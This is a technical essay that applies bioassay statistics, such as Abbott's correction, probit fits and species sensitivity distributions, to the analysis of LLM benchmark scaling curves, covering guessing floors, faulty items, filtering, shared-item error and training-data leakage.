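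Estimates of the overall rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that nearly agree, with the compute needed for a given performance halving every six to eight months. Epoch AI's wider survey found estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and its own best guess was about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Epoch AI also noted that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Improvements that depend on scale can't easily explain that, and Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely cause.

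Some of these estimates rest on a weak design. In Epoch AI's example, the open model gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU than GPT-3 did with the same training compute. Using the trend for other GPT models to convert that gap into compute gives a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. In bioassay terms, this compares one dose of a new preparation with a series of doses of the standard. Finney called that design unsatisfactory because a single dose can't show whether the new line is parallel to the old one. He preferred at least three doses of each. That is easy to do with small models, but the benchmark curves that Zhang and colleagues fitted extend to at least 10²⁴ FLOP, 100,000 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs.

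## Floors and ceilings: guessing, faulty items and items no dose can solve

The curves fitted so far run from 0% to 100%. Real curves often start above 0%, because some insects die without any poison and a model can guess right. They may also level off below 100%, because some items have faulty grading that rejects every correct answer.

### Abbott's formula

Suppose that a proportion C of the insects would die during the trial anyway, and that the dose kills a share F of the rest. The total share dead is

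P = C + (1 − C)F,

so the share killed by the poison alone is

F = (P − C)/(1 − C).

Toxicologists call this Abbott's formula, after Abbott's *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide* (1925), though Finney notes that Tattersfield and Morris had used it a year earlier. It also corrects for infertile eggs in trials of egg-killing sprays.

In one of Finney's examples, a spray that contained no derris affected 21 of 129 grain beetles (16.3%). The weakest dose of one derris root affected 46%. With C at 17%, the root itself affected (0.46 − 0.17)/0.83, or 35%, of the beetles that would otherwise have been unaffected. Finney also used the treated batches to estimate C, since a weak dose that kills a smaller share of insects than died in the untreated group suggests that the untreated figure is too high. When the formula gave a negative kill for a batch, he kept it in the fit so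 that each batch had its proper influence on the line.

### Four-option questions

A model that picks at random among four options is right 25% of the time, so C is 0.25. A model that knows the answers to half the items and guesses on the rest scores 62.5%, which is the true midpoint of the curve. A score of 50% means it knows only a third of the answers.

Suppose the invented benchmark of 400 items used four-option questions.

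| Training compute (FLOP) | Items the model knows | Expected score | Probit of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 6.7% | 30.0% | −0.52 |
| 10²⁴ | 30.9% | 48.1% | −0.05 |
| 10²⁵ | 69.1% | 76.9% | 0.73 |
| 10²⁶ | 93.3% | 95.0% | 1.64 |

A probit line fitted to these scores without a correction puts the midpoint at 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter of the true 3.2 × 10²⁴. The fitted line is also too flat, with a spread of 1.4 factors of ten instead of 1. With 400 items, the chi-square would average about 11, compared with 2 if the line fit, and the analyst would probably notice the poor fit. With 100 items it would average about 4, which passes the usual test.

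Correcting for guesses restores the midpoint and the slope but can't restore the lost precision. Bliss allowed for this by reducing the number of insects in proportion to the deaths among the untreated ones. Finney showed that the loss is larger, and that the ordinary weight has to be multiplied by

F/(F + C/(1 − C)).

For the weakest model, Bliss's rule reduces the weight from 108 to 81, while Finney's reduces it to 18, because most of that model's right answers are guesses. The four models' total weight falls from 680 to 366, and the standard error of the midpoint rises from 0.038 to 0.056.

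### When the background depends on the dose

Abbott's formula requires the two causes of death to operate independently. For a benchmark, this means that models of every size must have the same 25% chance on items they don't know. Partial knowledge breaks this condition, because a model that can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance, and larger models can presumably rule out more options. The floor then rises with compute, and the correction counts some partly known items as known.

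The floor can also fall, because weak doses can act differently from strong ones, as when a little cyanide protects insects. Where the low doses departed from the line, typically below a kill of about 20% to 35%, Bliss advised fitting the line to the higher doses only, since the low ones were usually of little interest. That advice suits insecticide makers better than people predicting when models will first solve a dangerous task, who need the low end of the curve.

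Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in AI. They tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks, including the 14,042 questions of MMLU, and scored each model by the probability it gave to the right answer. As training compute grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, dipped and rose again. The two patterns roughly cancelled, so overall performance stayed flat until scores on both groups of questions began to improve.

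They suggest that mid-sized models learn an easier task that points to the wrong answer. One hard question asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² FLOP gave an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". They gave 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", which is below chance.

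Some of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They ranked difficulty by the answers of the smaller models, the same models that show the early fall and rise. If the very smallest models spread their probability evenly and slightly larger ones start to favor arbitrary options, the questions where they favor a wrong option will look hard and show a fall. One of the "easiest" questions asks what share of Americans favored the Social Security Act in 1935. The small models' probabilities decreased down the list of options, from 44% for the first to 9% for the last, and the first happened to be right. Sorting the questions with one set of small models and measuring the trend with another would show how much of the effect remains.

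Newer work allows for such items instead of assuming a floor of 25%. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fit each item with a curve that has its own floor and ceiling, using the answers of 114 models released since 2023. They let the floor drop below chance because a wrong option can systematically attract models.

### Items that no dose solves

Some insects may survive any dose the experimenter can give, and some items may stay unsolved at any level of compute. If D is the share of such items, the curve becomes

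P = C + (1 − C − D)F.

The curve starts at C, levels off at 1 − D and has its midpoint halfway between them. Questions with a wrong answer key fit this formula exactly if models that can't solve them guess, and so match the wrong key a quarter of the time, while models that can solve them never match it. Such questions add to the scores of weak models and lower those of strong ones.

Land and Bikel use this reversal to find wrong answer keys. They fit each item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 100% and once with it forced to 0%. If the second fit is better, stronger models agree with the key less often than weaker ones. This works better than estimating the ceiling from a single fit with the ceiling left free, which can settle on a poor solution. For example, one mislabelled item got a fitted ceiling of 73%, although its curve was falling.

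The method flagged 874 of 19,164 items across seven benchmarks, four that test judgments of which answer is better and three of science and mathematics questions. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest, which implies roughly 6% to 7% of all items were faulty. However, these verdicts came mostly from GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgments of several other strong models. If strong models share a mistake, both the method and the check on it will treat a correct answer key as wrong. Later benchmarks had copied many of the errors from earlier ones, such as the GSM8K mathematics set.

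Ignoring even a modest D distorts the top of the curve. If 8% of the items in the original invented benchmark were impossible, a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would score 91.4% instead of 99.4%. The uncorrected curve reaches 91.4% at only 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Counting faulty items

Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are invalid, even though three experts reviewed each candidate task before it was included. They checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved and judged 14 invalid, for example because passing the tests required something missing from the description. The same rate among all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two submissions solved gives 10%.

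OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a higher figure. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the benchmark, not counting any flaws in the other 362 tasks. The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case, the tests called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the task description.

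By September 2026, Vals AI had recorded a score of 97.0%, which leaves only 15 tasks unsolved, so the best system must have passed at least 67 of those 82 tasks. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 84%. OpenAI had already seen GPT-5.2 solve 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Exposure to the answer, rather than better programming, made these tasks solvable.

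Land and Bikel found a similar sign of exposure in one reward model, a type of model that scores other models' answers. It agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38% for its peers. They thought the model had either seen the benchmark data in training or been tuned too closely to it, but could not tell which.

Faults can also make an item too easy. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, yet the best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks have tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers found such tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, and AI-assisted reviewers in 4.1%. Thin tests lower an item's tolerance instead of making it immune, so the share of broken items is not an estimate of D. *SWE-Bench Pro is even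 worse* describes a separate audit of the full set that counted only unsolvable tasks and estimated their share at 15% to 24%.

Human judges also create a ceiling. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, so METR divided the acceptance rates of AI fixes by 0.68. This is the formula with C = 0 and D = 0.32. But maintainers had merged all of those human fixes when they were first written. The 32% rejection rate therefore probably reflects changed standards or disagreement between maintainers, who would accept some of the rejected fixes on repeated review.

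AI systems now do much of the searching for faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a tool that looks for defects in a task's definition without running an agent on it, though experts must still confirm its findings. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), one AI system checks the answers in a set of medical calculations, and a second recalculates them from the patient's notes without seeing the original answers. Physicians then judge whether the flagged errors matter clinically.

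### A ceiling or a slowdown

Analysts sometimes skip the audit and estimate D by fitting an S-curve with a free ceiling to scores over time. But a slowdown in progress can produce the same scores as a ceiling. Suppose models improve by the equivalent of ten times more compute each year, the sound items have a spread of one factor of ten, and 20% of the items are impossible. The last column shows how much models would have to improve each year to get the same scores on a benchmark with no impossible items.

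| Year | Score | Equivalent yearly improvement with no impossible items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7% | |
| 2 | 40.0% | 7.7 times |
| 3 | 67.3% | 5.0 times |
| 4 | 78.2% | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 79.9% | 1.1 times |

Fitting a curve cannot distinguish these two histories. Informal fits to the score trends on four leaderboards all levelled off below 80%, which would mean that more than a fifth of the items were faulty. Brand and Denain's estimate for SWE-bench Verified was at most half that, so slower progress was the more likely explanation. The top score on that benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit, and an analyst who knew about the 82 flawed tasks could easily have concluded that scores were approaching a ceiling of 84%. A later score of 97.0% rules out that ceiling.

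It is safer to estimate D by auditing the unsolved items and then hold it fixed while fitting the rest of the curve. Other benchmarks help distinguish a real slowdown from faulty items, because a slowdown should affect many benchmarks at about the same time, while faulty items affect only the benchmark that contains them.

### Ceilings that depend on the training method

An experiment that controls the dose avoids this confusion. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. They measured the dose in GPU-hours, the hours of work done by one AI chip, and fitted the curve

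P = R + (A − R)/(1 + (m/x)^B),

where x is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R the model's pass rate at the start, A the ceiling, m the midpoint and B the steepness. This is a logistic curve in log compute with R as its floor and 1 − A in place of D. Like Bliss, they left out the lowest doses, here the first 1,500 or so GPU-hours, because the fits were more stable without them.

The ceiling depended on the method. With the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same mathematics problems, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. The programs that generated answers and the ones that learned from them had been calculating slightly different probabilities, and the change reduced this mismatch. Three repeated runs of the final recipe had ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so the gain is far larger than the variation between runs.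 Bigger batches of problems, longer answers and a larger model also raised the ceiling. The larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

Many of the problems that looked immune therefore only needed a different treatment, like insects that survive any amount of one poison but die from another. However, no improvement in mathematical ability will make a model match a wrong answer key.

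Even for one method, the fitted ceiling doesn't show how many problems are out of reach. Khatri and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, so when the ceiling is 0.61, the remaining 39% may come partly from problems the model solves only some of the time.

The curves were good at predicting how the same method would perform with more compute. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched its results up to 100,000. But a curve fitted to the earlier method would have predicted a limit of 52% however much compute was used, 9 points below what the corrected method could reach.

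## Which items are tested: sampling, reuse and selection

The errors calculated for benchmark curves so far assume that each model faced its own random sample of items. An insect trial can meet that assumption because the experimenter draws a new batch of insects for each dose. Strictly speaking, according to Finney, the experimenter should also assign batches to doses at random. A benchmark gives every model the same items, and its designers didn't choose them at random.

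### Four scores from one set of items

In the invented benchmark, four models gave 1,600 responses to only 400 items. If the items have fixed thresholds, each score counts the tolerances below that model's compute, and all four counts come from the same 400 tolerances. A set with too many hard items therefore lowers all four scores together. For a smaller model with expected score Pᵢ and a larger one with expected score Pⱼ, the covariance of the two scores is

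Pᵢ(1 − Pⱼ)/n,

where n is the number of items. With separate samples it would be zero.

Including these covariances raises the standard error of the midpoint from 0.038 to 0.052 and widens the 95% range from 2.7–3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 2.5–4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For estimating the midpoint, the 1,600 responses provide as much information as about 860 responses to separate items.

Testing more models hardly reduces the standard error. With ten models at each level of compute, the usual formula would give 0.012, but the average of 400 tolerances would still have a standard error of σ/√400, or 0.050, even if the analyst knew every item's tolerance exactly. Chance within items makes little difference when each model attempts each item once. If the spread of difficulty is 0.8 factors of ten and the spread within items is 0.6, the standard error is still about 0.050.

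The slope is much less affected, and its standard error stays at 0.041. The chi-square test does not detect the larger error in the midpoint. Scores that move up and down together lie closer to a line than independent scores would, so the chi-square averages about 1.1 instead of 2. A heterogeneity factor calculated from it would not widen the error bars.

Real evaluations may understate their errors by more than this example does. The usual formula's estimate is 27% too low here, while *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026) as finding that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

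### Why reuse helps comparisons between models

Suppose two models score 70% and 75% on the 400 items. If they had taken separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 3.2 percentage points, and the gap could easily be chance. If they took the same items and the thresholds are fixed, the stronger model solves everything the weaker one does plus another 20 items. The standard error is then 1.1 points, less than a quarter of the gap.

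Biologists use the same principle when they give each dose to one animal from every litter. Finney describes such designs and suggests that, if the response were a minor reaction that an animal could repeat without harm, one animal could replace a whole litter. A benchmark treats an item in almost exactly this way. He adds that using litters in the design but ignoring them in the analysis would be improper and could mislead.

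The gain from pairing depends on how much the models tend to get the same items right. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Pairing the answers reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 percentage points to 1.3, which implies a correlation of only about a third between two models' results. The models scored between 24% and 29%, so lucky guesses may have lowered the correlation. Five of the 15 differences between models were significant with or without pairing, and only three remained so after correction for multiple comparisons.

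The larger error, 0.052, applies to claims about tasks in general. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If the invented items have sharp thresholds, a model's benchmark accuracy has no sampling error, because a rerun would give the same score.

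More attempts per item reduce only the error that comes from chance variation in the answers to each item. NIST compares two sets of reasoning tasks on which the tested models averaged about 83%. Results on "Penguins in a Table" varied more from question to question than results on "Formal Fallacies", but were more consistent on each question. An evaluator with money for more testing would therefore gain more from new questions on "Penguins in a Table", and could gain more from repeated runs on "Formal Fallacies".

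### Broods and passages

Insects from one brood tend to be alike in tolerance. If an experimenter uses a different brood for each batch, the number killed varies more from batch to batch than it would if deaths were independent. In the extreme case Finney describes, the insects in each batch either all die or all survive, so a whole batch provides no more evidence than one insect.

A more explicit remedy than the heterogeneity factor gives each batch its own probability of death, drawn from a beta distribution with mean P. The number of deaths then follows a beta-binomial distribution, with variance

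nP(1 − P)[1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the batch size and ρ the correlation between two insects in the same batch. Even a small ρ matters. In the ethylene oxide trial on grain beetles, the batches averaged 29 insects and the heterogeneity factor was 3.95, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.1. With that correlation, no batch is worth more than ten independent insects, however large it is.

Benchmark items can also come in related groups, as animals come in broods. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, cites reading tests such as DROP and SQuAD, which ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into many languages. Suppose the 400 invented items were five questions on each of 80 passages, and the log tolerances of questions on the same passage had a correlation of 0.3. The smallest possible standard error of the midpoint would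 rise from 0.050 to 0.074.

Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds the observed covariances between scores on questions about the same passage. If those scores are unrelated, it equals the ordinary standard error, and if they always agree, each passage counts as one observation. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, the clustered error of a model's score averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary one, depending on cluster size and how strongly the questions in a cluster were related. Another remedy is to resample whole passages at random and measure how much the score changes. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this and also treats repeated answers to the same question as a cluster.

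### Items that survived earlier models

Designers who want a hard benchmark often test candidate items on current models and keep those the models fail. The items they keep are like the survivors of an earlier dose. If thresholds are fixed and the filtering model has log compute x₀, no remaining item has a tolerance below x₀. For any larger x, the benchmark curve becomes

P(x) = (F(x) − F(x₀))/(1 − F(x₀)),

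where F(x) is the share of the original items with tolerances up to x.

Suppose the designers of the invented benchmark started with a large pool of candidate items, ran a model trained with 10^24.5 FLOP once on each, and kept only the items it failed. This model solves half of the pool. The last two columns show expected scores on the items that were kept.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Whole pool | Filtered items, fixed thresholds | Filtered items, spread of 0.6 within items |
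|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 6.7% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 10²⁴ | 30.9% | 0% | 12% |
| 10^24.5 (the filter) | 50% | 0% | 28% |
| 10²⁵ | 69.1% | 38% | 50% |
| 10²⁶ | 93.3% | 87% | 87% |

With fixed thresholds, the score stays at zero until compute exceeds the filter level, then immediately rises at its fastest rate. The midpoint moves up from 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the standard deviation of log tolerance falls from 1 to 0.6. An analyst who didn't know about the filter might conclude that the subject suddenly became learnable at 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or that its problems are nearly all equally hard.

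If each item also has its own spread, so that a model's result on it can change between attempts, the filtering model scores 28% on a second attempt at the items it has just failed. This is analogous to the repeated-dose experiment on fish, with the failed items corresponding to the fish that survived the first dose. The 28% comes from chance alone, so a designer should rerun the filtering model before treating a higher score from its successor as progress.

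*Humanity's First Exam* used a mild filter of this kind, keeping a starting question if at least one of 20 tries, spread over five models, failed. A question that every model solves 97% of the time would have a 46% chance of being kept. The filter therefore removed only some of the easy questions, which is consistent with the best models' near-perfect scores on a single try.

Filtering also concentrates faulty items, because an item with a wrong answer key passes almost any filter. If 6% of a pool is faulty and the filtering model solves 93% of the sound items, nearly half of the items it fails are faulty. OpenAI audited the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, so a high rate of flaws was to be expected, and that rate is weak evidence about the tasks that o3 did solve.

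Designers may also cut off the hard end of the distribution. Esposito and Zhang (2026) note in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that designers choose items purposively, usually ones with a clear question and a verifiable answer. This probably removes some of the hardest problems in a field, including those on which experts disagree. A model that scores near 100% on such a benchmark may do much worse on the field's problems as a whole.

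### Items that leak into training

When an item and its answer enter the training data, a model may solve the item from memory. The item's tolerance then falls, but only for models trained after the leak. Finney describes a similar problem in trials where the experimenter tests the doses in ascending order. If the insects' susceptibility drifts during the day, the response to dose can look steeper or shallower than it is.

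Newer AI models also tend to be trained with more compute. Suppose that by the time developers trained the four invented models, 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the items had leaked, with easy and hard items equally likely to leak. If models solve every leaked item, the scores become 6.7%, 37.8%, 75.3% and 95.3%. The fitted midpoint falls from 3.2 × 10²⁴ to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the slope rises by only about 5%. The points still lie close to a line, so the leak would be hard to detect from the curve.

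Esposito and Zhang argue, but don't measure, that easy items leak more often because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies of them circulate. If they are right, leaks matter less for the scores of strong models, which would have solved the easy items anyway. In SWE-bench Verified, however, some tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible also showed signs of exposure.

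Keeping the items secret is a more direct solution. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026), NIST will test models on data that developers can't see. Secrecy should keep tolerances from falling, but if every model is tested on the same hidden set of a few hundred items, their results still share the error from that set.

### A curve fitted to convenient species

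Toxicologists, like benchmark designers, often work with hand-picked test items, which in their case are species. To protect a river, they need to know how a chemical affects hundreds of species, but they can test only a few. They estimate a threshold for each tested species, such as its LC50 (the concentration that kills half the animals), and fit a normal or logistic curve, called a species sensitivity distribution, to the logarithms of the thresholds. Regulators often use the concentration at which the curve reaches 5%, which is estimated to exceed the thresholds of 5% of species, and may divide it by a safety factor.

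In a species sensitivity distribution, each species contributes one threshold, as each item does in a benchmark, and the curve shows how thresholds vary between species. Critics object that the species are not a random sample of any natural community. Laboratories test species that are easy to keep, such as water fleas, rainbow trout and a few algae, so the fitted curve describes only the tested species. The usual confidence limits assume random sampling, so they don't account for this problem, and they are already wide. With ten species and a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the standard error of the estimated 5% point is about a factor of three.

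Defenders reply that the method should be judged by whether it protects real communities of species. Researchers have compared the 5% concentrations with the results of experiments in artificial ponds, where many species live together. For a number of pesticides, concentrations below the 5% point caused little lasting harm, provided the curve included the groups most at risk, such as insects and crustaceans for an insecticide. This is a good defense of a cautious limit for those chemicals, but it does not show that exactly 5% of species would be affected.

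A benchmark could have a similar defense if its scores predicted success at real work, even though its items were not drawn at random. This would have to be checked for each kind of task with an equivalent of the pond experiments, and each check would support only the use it tested. For example, showing that scores predict which model is better would not show that the benchmark curve describes how difficulty is distributed among real tasks.

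### One tolerance or many

An insect's tolerance is for one poison. For mixtures of two, Finney adopts a proposal by Plackett and Hewlett (1948) that gives each insect two log tolerances, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. An insect dies if either poison exceeds its tolerance. Suppose each dose alone would kill half the insects. The mixture kills half if ρ is 1, three quarters if ρ is 0 and all of them if ρ is −1. In general it kills

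3/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

The correlation can depend on how the two poisons are applied. Hewlett and Plackett later tested pyrethrins with DDT on flour beetles, and found a positive correlation when they applied the mixture as a film and a negative one when they sprayed the beetles directly.

For benchmark items, two families of models take the place of two poisons. If one model from each family solves half the items and at least one of the two solves two thirds, ρ is 0.5. But some of the disagreement is chance, because the same model can solve an item on one run and fail it on another. With a spread of 0.8 between items and 0.6 within them, at least one of two runs of the same model would solve 64% of items, giving an apparent ρ of 0.64. Dividing 0.5 by 0.64 gives a correlation of about 0.78 between an item's underlying difficulties for the two families. Without repeated runs, an analyst would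 overestimate how much the families disagree.

Recent studies suggest that models agree substantially about difficulty, but not enough to give every item a single tolerance. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* found high or moderate agreement between models, depending on the criterion for learning a task. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 safety questions, and reports that 1% to 3% of the questions are enough to predict performance. That implies the questions overlap a great deal, though a total can be predicted well even if models disagree about the difficulty of individual questions. Models agree less with people about difficulty. On GPQA's hardest set, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and difficulty for 22 models, though the labels may be inaccurate.

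Item response models can estimate these difficulties, but they need results from many AI models. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that adding items improves the estimates of the models' abilities but does little for the estimates of the items, which improve when more models take the test. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the scalable ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when their abilities did not follow a normal curve. Both conditions are common in AI evaluation, where the models tested may include a cluster of leading systems and a few much weaker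 ones.

In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated four properties for each of 41,871 items from the answers of only 12 models. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form at most 4,096 patterns, so many items must have had the same one. Their conclusion that the hardest items were well below the level of the best models is plausible, because it draws on whole benchmarks. Their estimates for single items, including signs of contamination, are much less reliable, and *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) points out that the analysis used them without any measure of uncertainty.
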